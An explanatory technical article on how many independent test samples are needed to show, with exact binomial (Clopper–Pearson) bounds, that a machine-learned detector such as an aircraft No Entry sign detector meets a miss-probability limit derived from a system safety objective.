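# How many test samples it takes to show that a machine-learned detector rarely misses

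## What a miss probability is and what a test can say about it

A machine-learned detector is a program that takes in sensor data, most often a camera image, and reports whether and where it contains a certain kind of object. Developers collect labelled examples and run a training algorithm, rather than writing the recognition rules themselves. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model, today usually a deep neural network, until the model's outputs match the labels well. Such detectors find pedestrians for cars and tumours in medical scans. They all miss some of the objects they should find, and where a miss can hurt somebody, the developer has to show that misses are rare enough. The usual evidence is a test in which the developer runs the finished detector on inputs that played no part in its training, counts the misses, and infers from the count how often it will miss in service.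 The number of inputs needed can range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, depending on the case.

The main example below comes from Pai (2025), *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which studies an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network detects No Entry signs in video from a forward-facing camera. From a safety objective for the system, Pai derives a limit of about 0.124 on the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image.

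### Hits, misses and false alarms

For each image, the network in this system outputs either a detection or a non-detection. A detection includes a bounding box (a rectangle around the supposed sign) and a class label. If the image contains a sign and both the box and the label are correct, the output is a hit. Any other output on an image with a sign is a miss, so a box around the wrong patch of tarmac is a miss, as is no box at all. A false alarm is a detection on an image without a sign.

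Misses and false alarms have different denominators, and mixing them up can make a poor detector look excellent. The miss rate divides misses by the number of inputs that contain the object. If 50 of 1,000 images contain a sign and a detector misses 10 of them, its miss rate is 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 images instead gives 1%, and adding 9,000 pictures of empty taxiway would lower that figure to 0.1% without the detector finding any more signs. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that testing a stop-sign recognition component for misses requires no images without a stop sign. Sample sizes for the miss rate therefore count only inputs that contain the object, and a developer who also cares about false alarms needs additional scenes without it.

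False alarms usually matter too, because a component that answered "stop sign" to every image would never miss a stop sign. Pai ignores false alarms to keep the derivation simple, and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

A trained network that no longer learns in use is a fixed function, so if it is given an identical image a thousand times, it will either detect the target every time or miss it every time. Pai calls this behaviour systematic, and it seems to leave no room for probability.

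The randomness is in the inputs. Nobody can predict which image the camera will deliver next, at what distance from the sign, in what light, with how much dirt on the lens. If the detector fails on some of the possible images, then the chance of a miss is the chance that one of those images arrives. Written out:

p = Σ m(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x that contain the object. Pr(x) is the probability that the next such input is x, and m(x) is 1 if the detector misses on x and 0 if it hits. So p, the per-input miss probability, is the total probability of the inputs on which the detector misses. It is also the long-run fraction of misses when inputs are drawn according to Pr.

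Reliability engineers call the distribution Pr the operational profile. Where inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, as in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). People in machine learning call this sum or integral the generalisation error, which is the expected error of a trained model on new inputs when a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this equals the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508.

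To illustrate the formula, suppose a camera can produce only five different images of a sign, and the detector misses the sign in two of them.

| Image | Detector's result | Frequency at airport A | Frequency at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | hit | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Rain | hit | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Night, sign lit | hit | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Low sun behind the sign | miss | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Snow on the sign | miss | 0.01 | 0.10 |
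| **Miss probability p** | | **0.05** | **0.16** |

The network has the same parameters at both airports, but its miss probability is comfortably within the limit of 0.124 at A and above it at B. A miss probability therefore depends on both the detector and the conditions of its use, and a figure quoted without those conditions is incomplete. Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that this is true of software in general, since two users of the same program can face different probabilities of failure if one often enters the inputs that trigger a fault and the other hardly ever does.

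The number of faults is a poor guide for the same reason. At airport A, retraining that fixed the low-sun failure would cut p from 0.05 to 0.01, while fixing the snow failure would cut it only to 0.04. At airport B, the snow failure matters more. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures per year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

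### What makes a fair sample

Nobody can compute the sum for real images, because there are far too many possible inputs and their exact probabilities are unknown. A test uses a sample of inputs instead, and the simplest theory requires those inputs to be independent and identically distributed (IID).

"Identically distributed" means that every test input comes from the same distribution, which must match the distribution in service if the test is to support a claim about service. "Independent" means that the result on one input does not change the odds for any other. Successive video frames of the same sign violate this, since whatever hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. When both conditions hold, each test input behaves like one toss of a biased coin that comes up "miss" with probability p, even though the network itself is deterministic.

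Good engineering habits can make the first condition harder to meet. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which seeks out hard and suspicious cases so developers can fix faults, from acceptance testing, which tests the system as if it were already in use. A folder of difficult images collected over a project is excellent for debugging, but a detector's miss rate on those images does not estimate p. For example, the toy detector would have a miss rate of 100% on a test set of only glare and snow.

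Training data, the examples from which the algorithm sets the model's parameters, are unsuitable for a different reason. The algorithm has already reduced the errors on those examples, and a large network can get all of them right by something close to memorising. The difference between the generalisation error and the error on the training data is called the generalisation gap. To measure p directly, developers hold out a separate set of test data for that purpose alone. They do not train on it, tune settings on it or use it to pick the best of several models, because any of these would make it a sort of training set.

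Training and test data should normally come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, describe this as one of the most common assumptions in the field. However, they propose retraining with additional edge cases whenever the error bound is too high, and acknowledge that this may invalidate the assumption.

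### The true rate, the measured rate, the bound and the limit

Suppose that the sign detector faces 100 independent images with a sign in them and misses 10. Four different numbers are now in play.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True miss probability, p | the detector and the inputs in use | unknown |
| Measured miss rate | misses divided by samples | 0.10 |
| Upper confidence bound, at 95% | misses, samples and the chosen confidence | about 0.164 |
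| Limit, p′ | the safety objective, fixed before the test | 0.124 |

This test does not show that the detector meets the limit, even though the measured rate is below it, because luck could explain the result. A detector with a true miss probability of 0.13, which is too high, will miss 10 images or fewer in about 23% of all test sets of this size. The upper confidence bound allows for such luck. It is calculated from the test results and lies at or above p with a confidence chosen in advance. The developer may claim success only if the bound is no higher than the limit, and here it is well above the limit.

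Pai sets separate requirements for the true and measured miss rates. The generalisation error must be at most 0.124, and the miss rate in test at most 0.1. The test figure is a design target, deliberately set lower to allow for chance differences between the two rates. With 100 images, this gap is far too small. Testing more samples brings the upper bound on the true rate closer to the measured rate.

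The stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues has the same structure but stricter numbers, with a limit of 0.002 and a required confidence of 99.99%. On 100,000 images, a detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, but to pass, a detector must miss fewer than 149. Even with a test set this large, the measured miss rate must be about a quarter below the limit.

### What a confidence level promises

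The 95% in "95% confidence that p is below 0.164" refers to how reliably the test procedure gives a correct bound. If the whole test were repeated many times on the same detector, each time with a fresh set of 100 images from the same source, the number of misses would vary, and so would the bound. In at least 95% of the repetitions, the bound would be at or above the true p. The error probability δ, here 0.05, is the highest chance that the bound falls below the true p. People often misread the 95% as the probability that this particular detector has a p below 0.164, but the bound from a single test is either right or wrong, and the confidence level can't be used to tell which.

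The distinction matters when many detectors take the same test. Suppose 1,000 detectors take a test at 95% confidence, and 900 of them have miss probabilities above the limit. Up to 5% of those 900, or 45 detectors, may pass by luck. If 80 of the 100 good detectors also pass, then 45 of the 125 that pass (36%) miss too often, even though the test was done correctly. Calculating the probability that a particular detector meets the limit requires knowing or assuming how good the detectors were as a group before the test, as Bayesian methods do.

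The confidence level also accounts only for chance in which samples were drawn. Kläs and colleagues assume in their calculation that the test set is of perfect quality and represents the conditions of use. If the labels are wrong, or all the images were taken in summer, the computed bound can be badly off and the confidence level will not reflect it. Here, confidence means 1 − δ. Part of the machine-learning literature uses the word for δ itself, so Pai avoids it.

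### Why learned components receive numerical targets

Conventional aircraft software has no miss probability or anything like it. The safety assessment of a civil aircraft sets quantitative objectives, which are upper limits on the probability of harmful events, and engineers divide these among the parts of a system. Pai explains that until now they have applied them only to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. The guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and are based on rigour instead. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the higher the development assurance level, and the more the developer has to do to find and correct mistakes. A report from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quotes the main guideline, DO-178C, as aiming for software that "performs its intended function with a level of confidence in safety", but no number is attached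 to this confidence. Kaindl and Kramer find the same principle in the automotive standard ISO 26262.

Kläs and colleagues accept that a neural network is software and fails just as systematically, but they still argue for estimating its failure rate. Their reasons are that systematic faults that survive development also add to a system's overall failure rate, that a learned component very probably has such faults, and that good techniques exist for estimating how often they become active. Kaindl and Kramer add that learning from examples always leaves some errors, and that engineers can hardly verify a deep network by examining its internal structure. The argument seems sound for a detector with a limit like 0.124, because nobody expects such a component to be free of faults, and it is useful to know how often they cause failures.

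The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar approach. Under its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode wherever the safety assessment is quantitative. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. The estimates do not replace development rigour, and for now EASA will not accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment. Binding rules are still pending. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

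## The exact binomial bound and the smallest number of samples

The simplest test accepts a detector only if it hits on every one of n independent samples. A detector with miss probability p hits on a single sample with probability 1 − p, so it gets through the whole test with probability (1 − p)^n. The developer wants an unacceptable detector to get through with a probability of at most δ. The hardest one to catch has a miss probability right at the limit p′, since any worse detector gets through less often. So n must be large enough that

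(1 − p′)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p′) ≤ ln δ. The logarithm on the left is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p′)

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is the zero-miss number. For the sign detector, p′ is 0.124 and ln 0.876 is −0.1324. At 95% confidence, ln δ is −2.996. Dividing ln δ by ln 0.876 gives 22.6, so the test needs 23 images. A detector exactly at the limit would have a 5.4% chance of missing none of 22 images and a 4.8% chance of missing none of 23.

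The safety claim needs only 23 images because the limit of 0.124 is lenient and the test tolerates no misses. A detector that misses 10% of signs, as the design target allows, would pass only about one time in eleven.

No statistical test can require fewer samples than this minimum if hits and misses are the only evidence. A run with no misses is the best possible result, so any test that can accept a detector must accept one that produces such a run. With too few samples, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would do so more than 5% of the time, and the test would be wrong too often, however it treated other results. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the formula to a machine-learned detector for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The paper uses it for false acceptances instead of misses, and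 the resulting number of samples is necessary but not sufficient, because any error in the test raises the requirement. The minimum applies only to showing that a detector meets a limit, since a few samples with many errors are enough to show that a detector is bad.

### The rule of three

For small p′, ln(1 − p′) is very nearly −p′. At 95% confidence, −ln δ is 2.996, or roughly 3, so the formula shrinks to

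n ≈ 3 / p′

This is the rule of three. It also gives the upper confidence bound on p after n samples without a miss, which is about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). The rule always slightly overestimates the number of samples needed, because −ln(1 − p′) is a little larger than p′.

Medicine uses the same rule for complications that have not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, provided the rate is based on more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a risk of nearly 3%.

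The exact zero-miss numbers are as follows.

| Limit p′ | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Each row needs about ten times as many samples as the row above it, since n grows as 1/p′. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect. Going from 95% to 99.9% makes δ fifty times smaller but multiplies n by only 2.3, because n grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Someone writing a requirement can therefore choose a high confidence level with relatively few extra samples, while making the limit ten times smaller may make the test impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the general form of the rule, ln(1/δ)/n, to calculate that showing by sampling alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure.

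### Allowing some misses

A test that a single miss can end is hard on good detectors, and a developer may prefer a longer test that forgives a few. If a detector has miss probability p, the chance that it misses exactly j of n independent samples is

C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n samples are missed. The probabilities for each j form the binomial distribution, and adding them up from j = 0 to j = k gives the chance of k or fewer misses.

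Suppose that a detector has missed k of n samples. If p were far above k/n, a count this low would be very improbable. As p rises from 0 to 1, the chance of k misses or fewer falls steadily from 1 to 0, and at exactly one value of p it equals δ. That value is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound, p_U:

Σ C(n, j) · p_U^j · (1 − p_U)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k

When k = 0, only the first term remains, so p_U is 1 − δ^(1/n), as before. For larger k, p_U is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which software can compute.

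In *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Collins (2010) derives the bound by inverting a hypothesis test. The bound excludes every value of p for which the probability of getting the observed number of misses or fewer is at most δ. It excludes the true p only if the test produces a count that is this improbably low under the true p, and the total probability of all such counts is at most δ. This guarantee holds for every sample size and every p without approximation, so statisticians call the method exact.

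To plan a test, the developer picks k and finds the smallest n for which p_U is within the limit when there are k misses. The table gives that n for the sign detector at 95% confidence. For each k, the last column gives the factor that replaces the 3 in the rule of three. For one or more misses, the factors are half the chi-squared values that *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) tabulates for rare events.

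| Permitted misses k | Smallest n at limit 0.124 | Miss rate k/n | Approximate n at any small limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 0% | 3.00 / p′ |
| 1 | 37 | 2.7% | 4.74 / p′ |
| 2 | 49 | 4.1% | 6.30 / p′ |
| 5 | 82 | 6.1% | 10.51 / p′ |

The row for one permitted miss is easy to check by hand. A detector exactly at the limit hits on all 37 images with probability 0.876^37 = 0.0075 and misses exactly one with probability 37 × 0.124 × 0.876^36 = 0.0391. The sum is 0.0466, just under 0.05. With 36 images, the sum is 0.0519, which is above 0.05.

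Allowing one miss requires 14 more images than allowing none, allowing a second requires another 12, and the next three require 11 each on average. As the test grows, the highest miss rate that still passes rises towards the limit. A set of 100 images allows six misses, so the detector with ten misses in the previous section was well short of passing.

A test can also have too few samples for any result to pass. Collins gives the example of testing for a failure rate below 0.03 at 99% confidence with 100 samples. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.03 has a 4.8% chance of no failures in 100 trials. This is above the 1% that 99% confidence allows, so even a perfect result isn't enough. The test needs at least 152 samples for a perfect result to pass.

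The limit and the confidence level are easy to swap because both are often round percentages. Collins swaps them in the summary of the same report, stating that 29 trials without a failure, or 46 with one, show 95% reliability at 90% confidence. Those numbers are for 90% reliability at 95% confidence. For 95% reliability at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies that a program has learned by trial and error, gives 45 trials without a failure, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. A client who relied on that summary and ran 29 trials without a failure would have only 77% confidence in 95% reliability.

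### Twenty-nine out of twenty-nine

Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have relied on this arithmetic for decades. The standard NASA-STD-5009B covers the inspection of metal components whose fracture would be critical in crewed spacecraft. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), the inspection method and the inspector must together find at least 90% of flaws, with 95% confidence. One accepted way to demonstrate this uses at least 29 specimens with flaws of a chosen target size. In this report's terms, 90% detection is a limit of 0.1 on the miss probability, and 29 is the zero-miss number. *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* (Generazio) traces NASA's acceptance of the "29 out of 29" method to binomial analyses of inspection data from 1976 and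 1982.

AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains that cracks of the same size differ physically and are not all equally easy to find. It therefore defines the probability of detection for a given size as the chance of finding a crack drawn at random from all cracks of that size. The randomness comes from which crack is drawn, just as it comes from which images are drawn when testing a fixed neural network.

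Finding 28 out of 28 cracks gives a lower confidence bound of 0.899 on the probability of detection, so a 29th find is needed to reach 0.90. AFGROW also lists longer demonstrations with some misses, including 45 finds out of 46, 59 out of 61 and 98 out of 103. Its entry of 72 out of 75 is slightly too lenient. A method that misses exactly 10% of cracks would miss three or fewer out of 75 with a probability of 5.04%, just over the 5% limit, so the correct number of cracks is 76.

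The handbook criticizes the method because a demonstration at one crack size doesn't show how quickly detection improves with size and can't distinguish an adequate inspection from an excellent one. Even if an inspection never misses, 29 finds support only the 90% claim, and a method that finds 97.6% of cracks fails the demonstration about half the time. The US Air Force and others therefore prefer to fit a curve of detection probability against crack size. These are good reasons to want more information, but 29 finds still support the 90% claim.

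Specimens with suitable flaws are hard to make, and Koshti and colleagues offer a method that can work with fewer than 29. It uses the strength of the signal from each flaw, so it doesn't apply to inspections that record only hits and misses. It gets more information from each specimen, but it requires an assumption about how the signals are distributed. When the guidebook came out, NASA's technical authorities had to approve each use of the method.

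The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published similar guidance for equipment that detects contraband or dangerous substances. In *Pass-Fail Testing*, Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009) derive the same formula for the minimum number of trials, and stress that with only this many trials the equipment must get every one right. For larger tests, they show how to calculate the number of permitted errors with ordinary spreadsheet functions. They also require the probability of detection to stay constant during the test, because otherwise a binomial calculation may be meaningless.

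The same test result gives less confidence in a stronger claim. In an example from Gilliam and colleagues, a system gives 29 correct results in 30 trials. Its detection probability is then above 0.85 with 95% confidence, above 0.90 with 81% confidence, and above 0.95 with only 44% confidence. They warn that demanding a detection probability or confidence too close to 1 can require "impossibly large numbers" of trials, and advise looking for another verification method in such cases.

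### Fixing the number of permitted misses in advance

Suppose an inspector plans a demonstration with 29 cracks and misses one. Finding 45 of 46 cracks passes under the handbook's table, so the inspector could add 17 cracks and hope to find them all. AFGROW mentions the extra cracks as a practical nuisance, but adding them also creates a statistical problem.

A method whose miss probability is exactly 0.1, which the test should reject, has a 4.7% probability of finding all 29 cracks. It has a further 2.5% probability of missing exactly one of the 29 and then finding all of the next 17. An inspector who allows this extension gives the method two chances to pass, so the total error probability is 7.2% instead of 5%. Allowing a second extension, to 61 cracks with two misses, raises it to 9.0%. Starting again with 29 new cracks after a failure is no better, since the method has a 9.2% probability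 of passing in two such attempts.

Each line of the table is valid only if the developer chose it before the test, without seeing the misses. This is why the developer must fix both n and k beforehand, and why the first of Generazio's four conditions for using the binomial distribution is a fixed number of samples. (The others are independent trials, two possible outcomes, and the same true probability in every trial.) Once n is fixed, the developer can still compute the Clopper–Pearson bound for any number of misses. The error comes from using the number of misses to decide when to stop testing.

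Generazio recommends inspecting the entire set again after adding specimens. This may help with a human inspector, whose results vary between attempts, but not with a fixed network, which would give the same output as before on every old image.

A developer can allow for a second chance by planning it before testing begins. The simplest way is to split δ evenly, with an error probability of 2.5% at each stage. For a limit of 0.1, the detector then passes if it misses none of the first 36 samples or at most one of the first 54. The probability of a wrong pass is at most 5%, the sum of the two error probabilities. The first stage needs seven more samples, and the second eight more, than a single test at the full 5% would.

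Researchers make similar mistakes with more elaborate methods. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) examine recent papers that certify the safety of control systems with conformal prediction, a technique for attaching guarantees to predictions. They find that one paper sets two parameters from the test data, although the theory requires choosing them beforehand. They also argue that conformal prediction doesn't bound a failure probability. For that purpose they recommend traditional binomial intervals and give Clopper–Pearson as a valid example.

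### Why the usual textbook interval fails

Many introductory courses teach a different formula, the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the measured miss rate, k/n, and z comes from the normal distribution. At 95% confidence, z is 1.645 for a one-sided bound and 1.96 for a two-sided interval. The square root estimates how much the measured rate varies from one test set to another. If the detector misses nothing, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval is [0, 0] at every sample size. The formula therefore gives a miss probability of exactly zero even if the detector was tested on a single image and found the sign in it.

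McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, compare the methods for 100 trials without an event. At two-sided 95% confidence, the Wald interval is [0, 0], the Clopper–Pearson interval is [0, 0.0362] and the Wilson interval is [0, 0.0370]. The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by computing the variation from the candidate value of p instead of the measured rate. It contains all values of p that satisfy

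(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n

For a safety limit only the upper end matters, so the one-sided bounds are more useful. For 100 samples at 95% confidence they are:

| Misses in 100 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.099 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

The Wald bound is too low in every row, especially when misses are rarest, as with a good detector. The Wilson bound is much closer but still slightly too low. With no misses it equals z²/(n + z²), which falls below 0.1 at 25 samples, while the exact bound requires 29. A detector that misses exactly 10% of the time would have no misses in 25 samples with a probability of 7.2%, so the actual confidence is about 93%, not the nominal 95%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals despite their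 greater width because it needs guaranteed bounds on a perception system's errors.

Statisticians often criticise Clopper–Pearson for being too cautious. Because the number of misses is a whole number, the real error probability is usually below δ. With 100 images and six permitted misses, a sign detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit passes only 2.9% of the time. McGrath and Burke find that Clopper–Pearson needs about 40% more samples than the other methods to estimate a rare probability to within 40% of its value, and they judge Wilson the best overall. But they want an interval of useful width with roughly the right coverage. A safety claim needs an error probability that stays below δ whatever the true p is, and for that the exact bound seems worth the extra samples. It may need few extra samples anyway, since McGrath and Burke cite work showing that one-sided Wilson and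 exact tests need the same sample size when the two tests are held to the same rates for both kinds of wrong decision.

The Wald formula is still used in planning, where the developer guesses a nonzero p̂, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a version of it, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), to plan tests of AI systems. If the developer expects the true failure probability to be about half the limit p′, the half-width of the interval can be at most about p′/2. This takes about 7.7/p′ samples at two-sided 95% confidence, or 769 samples for a limit of 0.01. The exact bound allows only two misses in a test of that size, but a detector at half the limit would miss about four on average. A good detector can therefore be likely to fail the exact test when the sample size comes from the Wald formula.

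## From a system safety objective to a limit per image

The calculations so far used the limit p′ without deriving it. For the sign detector, the limit of 0.124 comes from a safety assessment that starts with the whole aircraft and works down to a single image.

### The objective for the whole system

The emergency braking system warns the pilots when a taxiing aircraft gets close to an area marked by No Entry signs. The warning is meant to prevent errors such as entering a taxiway against the permitted direction or rolling onto a road that crosses it. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots still have to look out for signs and slow down, so the warning matters mainly when they are distracted.

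This makes the system an additional layer of protection, and its failures count as minor. Engineers grade each failure condition by its worst credible effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A minor one slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work, and its average probability may be up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. The FAA's 2011 advisory circular *AC 23 1309 1E* gives this limit for all four of its classes of small aeroplane. For catastrophic failure conditions, the limit ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, depending on the class.

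These round numbers involve a good deal of judgement. For small single-engine aeroplanes, the FAA started from a historical rate of about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, and the agency assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so it allowed each condition a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Less severe conditions are allowed to occur more often, and according to a note, the value for minor ones is an order of magnitude provided for reference.

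The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. Pai's tree starts from a malfunction of the alert, in which the crew either gets an alert for no reason or gets none when it needs one. The cause may be a random hardware failure, a fault in the cockpit warning system, or a malfunction of the braking controller, which may have received a wrong result from the detector. The tree follows normal practice in leaving out errors in conventional software, but it includes insufficient performance of the neural network, which Pai acknowledges is a departure from convention.

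Everything between the camera and the cockpit forms a single channel, so one failed element disables the whole function. A redundant design could have allowed each element a higher failure rate.

The numbers in the tree come from an earlier study of the same system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which allocated a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. This figure is then halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, on the assumptions that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average and that a flight lasts four hours. The halving makes most sense as a conversion from flights to signs, because the probabilities of missing two signs, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each, add up to 4 × 10⁻⁴. The length of the flight shouldn't matter, since the allocation is already per flight. Pai is slightly imprecise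 about the units here, but the calculation below shows that this has little effect on the final limit.

### Twelve images and one decision

The system confirms a sign if the network's outputs for at least 6 of 12 consecutive images are hits, in any order. Engineers call this kind of rule a voting gate. An objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would be very hard to meet if the system had to recognise each sign from a single image.

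The number of images, 12, depends on how much time the detector has. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 m/s every second, and the detector has to work from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and needs another 20 to stop. This leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Pai doesn't repeat the original derivation, but 12 images in 1.2 seconds would mean about ten per second.

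The system fails to confirm a sign if it misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If each image has the same miss probability p and the images fail independently (which Pai concedes they do not), the number of misses follows the binomial distribution from the previous section:

Pr(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7, …, 12

For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.68 × 10⁻⁵. The term for eight is 0.32 × 10⁻⁵, and the other four add almost nothing. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten therefore leads to a missed sign about once in 20,000 encounters.

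The limit p′ is the value of p at which the sum equals 2 × 10⁻⁴. There is no simple formula for p′, but it can be found by trial and error because the sum rises steadily with p. At p = 0.12 the sum is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and at 0.13 it is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The solution is 0.1239, which Pai reads off a graph as about 0.124.

### The design target

Pai picks the design target of 0.1 as a round number below the limit, rather than deriving it from this calculation. The gap between the two is only 0.024, so the test requires 26,393 independent samples.

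The ten requirements are slightly confusing here, because one also applies the 0.1 limit to the true miss probability, while another allows that probability to be as high as 0.124. The safety objective requires only 0.124, so it makes most sense to read 0.1 as the miss rate to reach in testing.

### How the voting rule and the objective move the limit

The voting rule strongly affects the limit. The following table compares three versions of the rule, with the objective fixed at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

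| Hits required out of 12 | Misses that prevent confirmation | Limit p′ | Chance of a missed sign if p = 0.1 | Zero-miss number at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.1725 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.1239 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.0834 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 35 |

For the same three rules, Pai gives a range of about 0.087 to 0.177 for the miss probability, which is a little too high at both ends. With 7 required hits, the design target of 0.1 would be above the limit, and a network that barely met that target would miss signs nearly three times as often as the objective allows.

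If only misses mattered, the developer would require a single hit. The system would then overlook a sign only if the network missed it in all 12 images, and the limit would rise to 0.49. Requiring 12 hits would lower the limit to about 0.000017. However, more lenient rules produce more false alarms. Suppose that the network wrongly reports a sign in 1% of images without one, again independently. A single-hit rule would then produce a false confirmation in 11% of 12-image sequences. Requiring 6 hits would reduce that rate to about one in a billion, and requiring 5 would make it about 85 times higher than with 6. Pai doesn't make this calculation, and real false alarms would probably come in runs, but choosing the best rule must involve some such trade-off between misses and false alarms.

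Changing the safety objective has much less effect. Without the halving, an objective of 4 × 10⁻⁴ would give a limit of 0.138 instead of 0.124. For three of the FAA's four classes of aeroplane, the objective for a major failure condition is a hundred times stricter than for a minor one. If the detector's share became a hundred times stricter too, the limit would fall only to 0.062, half its present value. The limit changes so little because a missed sign takes at least seven missed images. Its probability therefore grows roughly with the seventh power of p, so a small reduction in p lowers it greatly.

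An error of a factor of two in the allocation, or in the number of signs per flight, changes the limit by little more than a tenth, so these estimates can be fairly rough. The seventh power comes from assuming that the 12 images are independent, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

### The tolerable miss ratio

One of the ten requirements concerns a single sequence of 12 images. A network with p = 0.1 misses the sign in 1.2 of the 12 on average, but some sequences go worse than others. The standard deviation of the number of misses is √(12 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 1.04. Pai adds one standard deviation to the mean and divides by 12:

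(1.2 + 1.04) / 12 ≈ 0.187

This is the tolerable miss ratio, the share of misses that the requirement allows in a sequence. It is higher than the limit of 0.124 because the limit applies to the long-run miss rate over all images, and the share of misses in a short sequence can easily exceed that rate.

The miss ratio is easy to confuse with the tolerance ε because both allow for chance. The tolerance is the largest accepted difference between the measured miss rate and the true one, and more test samples allow a smaller tolerance. The miss ratio describes how much 12-image sequences vary even when the true miss probability is known exactly. Testing more images doesn't reduce this variation, and the ratio isn't used to calculate the sample size.

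The ratio seems unsuitable as a strict ceiling. It would allow two misses in a sequence (0.167) but not three (0.25). A network exactly at the design target would exceed that limit in about 11% of sequences, even though the system as a whole would confirm nearly all signs and comfortably meet its objective. The ratio might be more useful in operation, as a warning if sequences with three or more misses became much more common than 11%.

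### Earlier work and a higher limit

In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer had already proposed a way to connect a network's error rate to the safety of a whole system. They would calculate an upper bound on a classifier's error, carry it up into the hazard analysis and compare the result with a tolerable hazard rate. Pai works down from the safety objective instead, so developers know the limit before they train anything. European guidance already asks applicants to link performance metrics to the safety assessment, and Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, start from that request. Pai objects that the 2024 issue of the guidance doesn't explain how to derive valid performance requirements from a safety objective. EASA (2026) has since released a third issue for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous applications.

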